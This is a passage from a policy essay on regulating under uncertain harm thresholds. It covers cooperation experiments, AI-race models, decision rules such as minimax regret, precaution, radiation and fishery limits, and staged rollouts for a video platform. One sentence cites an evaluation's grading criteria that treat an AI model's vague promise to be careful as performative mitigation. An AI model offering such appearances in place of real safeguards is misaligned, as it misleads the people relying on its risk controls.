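| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 9 failed for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed as the threshold's range widened from 10 to 20, as the formula predicts. The average contribution fell from 15.1 chips when the threshold was known to 7.7 when the range was widest, yet the average pledge rose from 14.7 to 15.8. In a later questionnaire, players who had faced the wider ranges said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. This is a reason not to treat the AI labs' endorsements of a slower pace as strong evidence that they will slow down.

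Research that narrows the range may still leave it too wide for competitors to hold back. Groups that faced a range of 140 to 160 contributed about 50% more than those that faced 100 to 200, but all of them still failed. The video platforms have a similar problem. If T averages 7, a single owner would stop at the bottom of any range up to about 5.3 wide, but five independent operators would do so only if the range were no wider than about 1.6.

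### Cautious and reckless outcomes

Barrett and Dannenberg's players start in danger and have to pay to reach safety. Restraint may be easier for competitors who are already safe and only have to stay where they are. Diekert examines this case by considering several users of the freshwater reservoir. A sole owner would increase use of the reservoir once or not at all.

The game always has a reckless equilibrium, because each user does best to take what it can if the others are about to drain the reservoir. If the level they know to be safe is valuable enough, there is also a cautious equilibrium in which everyone stays at that level. If the safe level is somewhat lower, the cautious users increase their use together once, then stop if the reservoir survives.

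Even cautious users take larger risks than a sole owner would, because each keeps the extra water it draws but shares the risk with everyone. In Diekert's worked example, N users who know that a share s of the reservoir is safe increase their total use by

((1 − β)N + β − ((1 − β)N + 3β)s) / 3β,

or by nothing if this is negative. With one user, this is the formula for a sole owner. With β = 0.95 and 20 percent known to be safe, the owner's increase of about 15 percent has an 18 percent chance of ruining the reservoir. Ten users add about 27 percent and have a 34 percent chance. At 35 percent, where the owner would stop, ten users still add about 10 percent.

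Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the users expect of each other. In a version of the example with ten users who are less patient, caution is often the best choice even for a user who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will be reckless. Diekert therefore disputes the sharp contrast that one-shot models find between known and unknown thresholds. A regulator might do better to ask rivals to stay at a level that has proved safe than to ask them to retreat from a level that has not been proved safe.

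Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that caution and recklessness can coexist, in their case between two AI firms. The firms choose how fast to develop their models while a safety threshold rises steadily, for example because researchers learn how to control stronger models. Whenever the leading firm's model is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

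If both firms race, their profits grow faster until disaster strikes. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race and by 10 percent when both stay at the threshold. Staying there is better for both firms if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10 percent a year, but each may still be tempted to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms always race, at intermediate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Holding back is harder if a firm can hide its progress until it releases an AI model, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's model makes restraint easier in one respect, since both firms know where the threshold is.

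Tan (2025) is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, the winner takes everything, and a disaster hurts both competitors equally no matter who causes it. A competitor who expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway can't escape the disaster by waiting, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. The two models differ mainly in whether restraint by one side can lead to restraint by the other. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can pause or resume at any time. Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters and sharing the winnings, so that a competitor loses less by coming second.

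States face the same question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause. It argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium if the downsides of racing outweigh the benefits of winning.

### Do warnings help?

If uncertainty about a threshold makes restraint harder, a warning that reduces that uncertainty might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people, who played a ten-round game in groups of six and received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning accurate to within 10 percent raised contributions to about the level seen when players knew the threshold from the start. Fewer groups suffered disaster, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A warning accurate to within 30 percent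 had little effect.

A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. The same researchers studied this with 750 participants in groups of five in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026). Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute up to four per round for ten rounds. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining tokens. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was now around 150, so they needed to contribute more. The table shows how many groups reached the old and new average thresholds.

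| Possible thresholds | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | Not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 80% | Not compared |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | Nearly all | 28% |

Both warnings raised contributions significantly, and the more precise one may have helped groups reach 100, though the evidence is borderline. But neither made groups significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. If platforms have spent years planning for a distant threshold, a warning may likewise lead them to do more, but not enough.

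The experiment also complicates the idea that uncertainty destroys cooperation. At the lower threshold, uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions, although somewhat fewer groups reached 100 tokens. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is probably because their range was narrower than in earlier experiments of this kind. At the higher threshold, 36 percent of groups failed even though they knew exactly how much to contribute. Members had to give three-quarters of their tokens on average to reach 150, compared with half for the lower threshold. How much people must give up to show restraint therefore seems to matter, as well as uncertainty.

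Pledges were more informative in this game than in Barrett and Dannenberg's, at least when players renewed them. Players' initial pledges did not reliably predict what their groups would contribute, but the pledges they made halfway through generally did. A regulator who relies on voluntary commitments could ask companies to renew them whenever important new evidence appears.

People who know each other may cooperate better than anonymous players. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports a fishing game with 256 fishers from four coastal communities in Colombia, who played in groups of four and could talk. They caught less when the fish stock had, or might have, a threshold below which it would recover more slowly. Cooperation did not break down, even when the fishers didn't know how likely the threshold was. But they always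 knew what stock level the threshold would be at, so the game did not test uncertainty about its location, as Barrett and Dannenberg's did.

### Platforms that compete for attention

Platforms have a further reason not to hold back, because the viewing time one gives up may go to a rival. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model services that can make themselves more addictive by lowering their quality. Users prefer to join less addictive services but, once they have joined, spend more time on the more addictive ones. If users have little time to spare, making a service more addictive mainly takes time away from its competitors. When addictive features are costly to develop, platforms can end up with so many that they could all earn more by cutting back together.

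Competition can also help users who have plenty of time. A monopoly can make its service very addictive without driving these users away, while competition forces companies to offer something better. Ichihashi and Kim also find that limiting usage can reduce the incentive to make a service addictive. An hour-a-day limit like the one in the KIDS Act might therefore improve the feed as well as reduce the time children spend on it.

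Their model has no threshold, but it suggests that a platform competing for scarce attention loses a lot by holding back. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, that loss is a large cB, so safety is self-enforcing only if uncertainty about the threshold is very small. An uncertain threshold is therefore a weak deterrent, and a regulator probably needs to enforce restraint. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same conclusion for the climate. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to enforce protection of the ozone layer.

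Enforcement doesn't have to cover the whole cost of restraint. In the poker-chip game, a fine of €0.20 for each missing chip would make safety self-enforcing for thresholds between 140 and 160, and a fine of €0.80 would do so for thresholds between 100 and 200. Neither fine would guarantee success, because players who expected the others to fail would still hold back their expensive chips. Only a fine above €0.95 would remove that risk. For the five video platforms, a cap at 5 or a charge of 4 per unit would produce the intensity a single owner would choose. The regulator would also have to be able to inspect the platforms' ranking settings, because hidden settings would make restraint harder, as hidden progress does between AI firms. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established companies, so a regulator should also check that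 its rules don't keep new competitors out.

These conclusions rest on games that differ from real markets in several ways. The games' groups of five or ten players are closer in size to a market with a few large platforms than to climate negotiations among nearly 200 countries. But companies are unequal, deal with each other for years and have far more at stake than students playing for a few euros. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the costs and uncertainty in such games to those in the real world. So there is no reason to expect cooperation between platforms to break down at the same level of uncertainty as it did in the laboratory. The experimenters also told players the range of possible thresholds and, in the climate games, that every value was equally likely, but nobody can give platforms that information.

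In another respect, the games may be too optimistic. Every player in the climate games shares in the disaster, but if a ranking algorithm drives out careful video makers, much of the loss falls on those makers and their viewers. If each of the five operators lost only 6 instead of 30 from crossing the threshold, they would go to x = 9.8.

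## What should be done when nobody knows the shape?

A regulator who enforces a cap has to choose a number, even if nobody knows whether divergence on the platform is smooth or has a threshold. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without that knowledge. For the video platform, four of these rules give caps between 4 and 6.7.

### Comparing decision rules

Suppose the regulator considers two cases. In the first, divergence is smooth, and viewers get 10x − 5x²/8 at setting x. In the second, there is a permanent threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 10, and viewers get an average of 10x − x²/2 − 5(x − 4) at settings in that range.

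The most familiar rule is to give each case a probability and choose the setting with the highest average value. Another unit of intensity adds 10 − 1.25x in the smooth case and 5 − x in the threshold case. If the two cases are equally likely, it adds 7.5 − 1.125x on average, which reaches zero at x = 6.7, so the regulator would cap intensity there. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* defends this rule, arguing that it is more useful to give one chemical a 90 percent chance of causing cancer and another a 40 percent chance than to treat both as dangerous until somebody proves otherwise. But equal probabilities are only a guess. If the regulator gives the threshold case a probability of three-quarters, the cap falls to 5.9, and at one-quarter it rises to 7.4.

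*Minimax regret* picks the setting whose largest possible regret is smallest, without needing a probability for each shape. In the smooth case the best setting is 8, and the regret at setting x is 0.625(8 − x)². In the threshold case the best setting is 5, and the regret is 0.5(x − 5)². Raising x from 5 to 8 reduces regret in the smooth case and increases it in the threshold case, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at about x = 6.6. Regret there is about 1.25 in either case. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes how the economist Charles Manski and his colleagues have used this rule to compare climate policies across six climate models. They saw no basis for choosing one model over the others.

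A more cautious rule, *maximin*, picks the setting whose worst possible outcome is best. At x = 4, viewers get at least 30 whatever the shape. A setting just above 4 might cross the threshold and leave them with about 2, so maximin sets the cap at 4.

A regulator may trust some probabilities but not others. For this case, Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, uses a rule that judges each policy by its worst expected value across all the probabilities the evidence allows. If the regulator accepts that T is evenly spread but won't put a probability on the shape, this rule sets the cap at 5, where viewers get an average of at least 32.5. If the regulator also doubts the even spread, the cap returns to 4.

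| Rule | Cap | Value if smooth | Average value if there is a threshold | Chance of crossing a threshold, if there is one | Cap if crossing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 6.7 | 38.9 | 31.1 | 44% | 4.4 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 6.6 | 38.7 | 31.2 | 43% | 5.1 |
| Best worst average | 5 | 34.4 | 32.5 | 17% | 4.2 |
| Best worst outcome | 4 | 30 | 32 | 0% | 4 |

Lowering the cap from 6.6 to 5 would leave viewers 4.4 units worse off if divergence is smooth and only 1.3 units better off on average if there is a threshold. But it would reduce the chance of crossing a threshold from 43 percent to 17 percent. A regulator who gives permanent losses more weight than they get in these averages might well accept that trade.

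Minimizing regret is not an especially cautious rule, as the last column shows. If crossing costs 60, each unit of intensity above 4 adds 10 to the expected loss, so the best setting in the threshold case is 4, which yields 32. At an intensity x above 4, regret in the threshold case is x²/2 − 8. It equals the smooth case's regret at x = 5.1, where both are about 5.2. The cap under the equal-probabilities rule changes more, falling to 4.4.

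The regret rule also depends on how the regulator divides up the possibilities. The figure of 6.6 comes from treating "there is a threshold" as one case and averaging over its position. Suppose the regulator instead counts every possible position as a separate case. At x = 4, the largest regret is 18, which occurs if T is 10 and the platform could have had 50 instead of 32. At any higher setting, T might lie just below x, and regret would be 30, so the rule now sets the cap at 4. I see no neutral way to decide which division is right, so a regulator who reports a minimax-regret cap should also list the cases behind it.

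### Cases missing from the list

The true shape may also be one that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each case a *degree of membership*, a number from 0 to 1 for how seriously the decision maker takes that possibility. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one. The decision maker can also assign a number to a "none of the above" case and set limits on how much better one choice might be than another in that case.

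Suppose a regulator is choosing between caps of 4 and 6.7 and gives the smooth and threshold cases a weight of 0.5 each. The higher cap is better by a weighted average of 4 units. Now suppose the regulator also gives an unforeseen case a weight of 0.1. If the lower cap would be better by at least 50 units in that case, this adds at least 5 in its favor, and the regulator should choose the lower cap. If it would be better by at most 30, this adds at most 3, and the higher cap is still better. If the advantage could be anything from 0 to 60, the regulator can't decide by comparing weighted averages.

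Dominitz and Manski treat the precautionary principle as a special case of this calculation, in which one choice is open to bad surprises and the other is fairly safe. They also find that weighting the worst-outcome rule in the same way can produce absurd results. For example, if every outcome is positive, a case that the decision maker considers impossible gets a weight of zero, so its weighted value is zero and it becomes the worst case. Their method still leaves the hardest judgment, how bad a surprise could be, to the regulator.

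Severe uncertainty also affects the choice between a cap and a charge. Weitzman's formula favored a charge when the regulator knew little about T but could still describe its beliefs with probabilities. Hill's result favors a cap when nobody can put probabilities on the cost of restraint. If the evidence gives only a range of possible costs, and the regulator judges each policy by its worst case, the best cap is always at least as good as the best charge, and strictly better if nothing specific is known about how quickly the cost of restraint rises. Under a charge, that unknown cost determines how far operators optimize, whereas a cap fixes the amount directly. The result concerns ignorance about costs, so it doesn't directly cover ignorance about where a threshold lies.

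### Does precaution forbid every choice?

Sunstein objected to strong precaution because restrictions also carry risks, so the principle can forbid every option, including the restrictions it calls for. Maximin can run into the same problem. If a cap might drive viewers to a foreign service that leaves them with nothing, the worst outcome under the cap is as bad as any other, and maximin no longer recommends the cap.

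The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the rule applies only in limited cases. Decision makers should guard against the worst outcome only if they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic, which rules out most far-fetched objections to a restriction.

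By this test, the video platform probably doesn't qualify. A cap of 4 guarantees viewers 30 units, but they could have 40 if divergence is smooth, and most people would care about gaining a third more. Crossing the threshold at x = 6 would leave them with 12 units, which is bad but better than the zero they would get with no optimization. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would meet Gardiner's conditions more easily. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) reserves precaution for a still narrower class of harm, the kind that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction.

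Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, answered Sunstein differently in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires *consistency*: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Suppose the regulator acts on any plausible mechanism for a permanent loss. Video makers could plausibly leave for good, so this version supports a cap. It would forbid the cap only if the cap could also plausibly cause a permanent loss. A return to misleading thumbnails would not count, because the platform could undo it. But if the regulator acted on any conceivable harm, the thumbnails would count, and the principle would both support and forbid the cap.

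Steel also requires *efficiency*. Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, decision makers should prefer those with fewer harmful side effects. This favors a cap on intensity over a ban on ranking.

Both replies seem to answer Sunstein's charge that the principle gives no direction, but they do so by making it depend on facts about each harm. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, takes a similar position on energy. It considers the main question to be which choice is actually precautionary, since a technology with its own risks may also reduce the risks of climate change.

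### How much evidence is worth waiting for?

A regulator who could run a test first might wait for the result before restricting anything. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers developed to help radar operators tell aircraft from noise, can help decide whether waiting makes sense. The regulator can make two errors: restricting a harmless system or permitting a harmful one. Their relative importance is

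r = (chance of no harm × cost of a needless restriction) ÷ (chance of harm × cost of a missed harm).

The test gives a score that tends to be higher for harmful systems. Let d be the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless systems, measured in standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and harmless systems average zero, the regulator should restrict a system when its score exceeds

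d/2 + (ln r)/d.

With d = 1 and equally important errors, the cutoff is 0.5, halfway between the two averages. If a missed harm matters 100 times as much, the cutoff drops to −4.1. Even a harmless system would almost never score that low, so the regulator would restrict it whatever the test found and has no reason to wait for the result. If a needless restriction matters 100 times as much, the cutoff rises to 5.1 and the regulator should permit the system at once.

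Between these extremes, the test could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. The width of this middle range depends on the quality of the test. In the table, the regulator is assumed to ignore any test with less than a 1 percent chance of changing its decision.

| Quality of the test (d) | Restrict at once | Wait and monitor | Permit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | r below 0.54 | 0.54 to 1.8 | r above 1.8 |
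| 1 | r below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17 | r above 17 |
| 2 | r below 0.0013 | 0.0013 to 775 | r above 775 |

On the video platform, viewers lose 10 units per quarter under a needless cap at 4, or 40 over a year. They lose 30 per quarter if the platform crosses a permanent threshold, or 1,200 over ten years. If harm and no harm are equally likely, r is 40/1,200, or 0.033. The regulator should then impose the cap immediately if its test has a quality of 1, but wait for the result if the quality is 2, provided that the platform stays below the threshold in the meantime. Divergence below a threshold is always zero, so measuring it has a quality of zero, and the regulator would have to act on the sizes of the two losses alone.

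The model may also explain why people can disagree so firmly about AI rules. A campaigner who puts r at 1/30 and an operator who puts it at 30 will both consider a test of quality 1 irrelevant, and they will demand opposite decisions. A better test would give both a reason to wait for its result. But they would still have to agree on how to interpret it, and the costs and the chance of harm are hard to estimate for a general-purpose AI model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

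### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can also be valuable because some choices can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. In their examples, a society can build on wild land now or later, but it can't restore the wilderness once it builds. If people expect to learn more about the benefits of preservation, leaving the land alone has extra value, called *option value*, because they can still act on what they learn.

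Suppose the video platform must choose between x = 4 and x = 8, and the smooth and threshold cases are equally likely. Compared with 4, a setting of 8 gains viewers 10 units per quarter if divergence is smooth and loses them an average of 4 units per quarter if there is a permanent threshold. The average gain is 3 units per quarter, or 120 over ten years. A regulator who expects to learn nothing should therefore allow 8 now, because waiting a year would lose viewers an average of 12 units.

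Now suppose a study will reveal the shape in a year. A regulator who waits can allow 8 if divergence is smooth and keep the platform at 4 if it isn't. The average gain is then 5 per quarter for the remaining nine years, a total of 180. Waiting is better by 60, even though going to 8 immediately looks better on today's odds.

This result depends on two conditions. A study that can distinguish the shapes must be under way, because otherwise a year's delay achieves nothing. The jump in divergence must also be hard to reverse quickly, because otherwise the platform would do better to go to 8 at once and retreat if the jump occurred. So "we need more research" is a good argument for a temporary cap only if somebody is doing research that could change the decision.

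Expecting to learn more doesn't always justify more caution. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) examines which preferences produce the precautionary effect, in which the best first decision is lower when the decision maker expects better information. The effect can also fail when the only way to learn about a higher setting is to use it. A regulator who values information may then have to take more risk, as the manager in Rogers's simulated lake did.

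### Radiation limits

Radiation regulators already deal with both shapes at once. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last thoroughly revised its protection rules, in 1991, it assumed that some injuries occur only above a threshold dose. It also assumed that, at the doses workers usually receive, cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose and has no threshold. This second assumption is called the *linear no-threshold model*.

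Dose limits can prevent injuries that occur only above a threshold dose. But under the linear model, a worker who receives 4 rem a year has twice the added cancer risk of one who receives 2, although both are within the legal limit of 5. The NRC therefore also requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The limits themselves also reflect more than thresholds, because the NRC set the cancer-related limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation would roughly match the risk of death in other industries.

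The US government is removing the adjustable half of this system. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The Energy Department dropped ALARA from its rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that in July the NRC proposed to drop it too, while continuing to use the linear model.

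The proposal would require operators to take specific protective steps as doses approached the limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the limits would stay the same. But the NRC's text would let workers exceed certain annual limits if they stayed within multiyear ones, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public dose limits.

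The NRC considers ALARA too subjective and open to inconsistent enforcement. It also says keeping ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit," though it estimates the whole proposal would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency has reaffirmed a model in which no dose is safe while removing ALARA, which follows from that model.

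The lack of a measurable benefit is weak evidence against ALARA. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at low doses it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. Under a standard estimate of about 5 percent added risk of fatal cancer per 100 rem, giving 10,000 workers an extra 0.1 rem each would cause about half a cancer death, while roughly 2,000 of them would die of cancer anyway. No study of that group could detect the difference, even if the linear model were exactly right.

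The NRC's complaint about vagueness is more persuasive, and it would also apply to AI. An instruction to keep divergence "as low as reasonably achievable" would leave operators and inspectors arguing about what is reasonable. A regulator could instead attach specific duties to specific levels, such as monthly satisfaction surveys above x = 4 and weekly ones above 5, but this does little to encourage improvement well below the cap. An AI regulator would also have no equivalent of the badge that measures a radiation worker's dose, because nobody has such a tool for optimization intensity.

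### Fishing limits and targets

Fisheries managers often use two reference points for a fish stock. The *limit* is a boundary they want to avoid crossing, such as a stock so small that the fish may fail to replace themselves. The *target* is the stock size or fishing rate they aim for. The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) says that the risk of crossing a limit should be very low. When managers know little about a stock, the agreement calls for them to set provisional reference points, perhaps borrowed from a similar stock, and to monitor the fishery more closely so that they can revise them.

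The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the northeast Atlantic, adds a buffer to its minimum limit for a fish stock to allow for errors in estimating the stock's size. It multiplies the limit by e^(1.645σ), where σ describes the uncertainty of the estimate. When the estimate equals the buffer level, there is about a 5 percent chance that the true stock is below the limit. For a limit of 100,000 tons, the buffer level is about 139,000 tons if σ is 0.2 and 193,000 if it is 0.4. Better surveys can therefore allow fishers to catch more by reducing σ.

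In the platform's terms, this buffer covers uncertainty about x, while the margins calculated earlier cover uncertainty about T. An AI regulator would need to allow for both kinds of uncertainty.

ICES also decides in advance how to respond when a stock shrinks. Below a trigger level, the advised fishing rate falls in proportion to the stock, so a stock at half the trigger level gets half the usual rate. The cuts begin before the stock reaches the limit, and scientists don't have to invent a new rule while fishers are losing income. Governments can still set catches higher than ICES advises.

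The system depends on accurate measurements. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and didn't end the moratorium until 2024. Rose and Kulka found in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999) that catch rates had risen while the cod declined, because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups. A manager who used catch rates as a proxy for the size of the stock would have thought it was growing as it approached collapse. Watch time could mislead a platform's regulator in the same way if some viewers left while the rest watched more.

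### Measures that help under either shape

A regulator can use this combination of a limit, a target and a planned response without first determining the shape. On the video platform, it might start with a provisional cap of 5. If divergence is smooth, viewers lose 5.6 units per quarter compared with the best setting, or 22.5 over a year. If there is a threshold, 5 is the best setting on average.

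Giving the cap an expiry date forces somebody to review it. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), for example, added conditional expiry dates to certain nuclear regulations. But a cap shouldn't lapse merely because nobody has found harm. Keeping it in force until the regulator completes the review would be safer. A provisional cap also fails if it is set above the threshold, or if it limits a stand-in for intensity, such as computing power, that soon stops tracking it.

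When the regulator does raise the cap, it can require a staged release. The grading instructions in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) classify a release to 5 percent of traffic, with an automatic rollback if errors exceed 2 percent, as genuine mitigation, but a promise to "be extra careful and monitor the situation" as performative.

The plan should also specify how many people the first stage must include. If a system makes errors for 3 percent of users, a trial with 100 users has a 42 percent chance of showing two errors or fewer, too few to trigger the rollback. A trial with 10,000 users would almost certainly trigger it. But even a large trial can miss a threshold that is crossed only when the whole audience uses the system.

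Keeping some users at a low intensity gives the regulator a comparison group. This helps separate the effect of the ranking from outside events, such as an election that makes everyone less satisfied.

But a comparison group can hide a shared loss. Suppose 5 percent of viewers stay at x = 4 while the rest move to 7. Before any jump, viewers at 7 get 45.5 and those at 4 get 32, a difference of 13.5. If the video makers then leave, both groups lose 30 and the difference is still 13.5, so the ranking looks just as beneficial. The regulator therefore has to compare each group with its own past as well as with the other group. It should also make sure that the comparison group is spared only the extra optimization and keeps its safety features, which TikTok's test reportedly withheld.

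Using several independent measures of the target makes a harm less likely to go unnoticed. If three measures each miss a third of harms, independently of one another, all three will miss only about 4 percent. But if all three are surveys of current users, none will reach people who have left. A better set might combine a survey of current users, interviews with former ones, and a count of how many careful video makers are still publishing. Even these can all miss a harm if the operator learns to influence them or if the harm affects people outside the platform, such as viewers' families.

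The regulator can also require a tested way to roll back. The operator would restore the previous ranking in one region, record how long this took, and check whether satisfaction recovered. The rehearsal can reveal that backups are missing or that staff don't know who may order a rollback. If divergence is smooth, any time the rehearsal saves in a later rollback reduces the loss from overshooting.

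A successful rehearsal is less reassuring if there might be a threshold past which the change is permanent. It shows that the operator can restore the software, but not whether the video makers would come back, because it happens before they leave.

Finally, the regulator should state in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or loosen the cap. For example, the platform might automatically return to its previous setting if satisfaction or the number of careful video makers fell by more than 5 percent. Because harm can be permanent, the regulator should require less evidence to tighten the cap than to loosen it. A year of good results at x = 5 should not be enough to allow 6, since T might be 5.1. Better evidence would be a successful trial in a separate country that lasted longer than video makers usually take to leave, or a warning detector that had already caught most thresholds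 in similar systems.

Stating the evidence beforehand makes it harder for the operator to dismiss bad results and for officials to keep demanding more proof. But it also lets the operator know which numbers to protect. If 5 percent is the trigger, an operator may pay just enough video makers to stay until the review is over. The regulator therefore needs the power to tighten the cap for reasons not on the list, and should have to explain them publicly.
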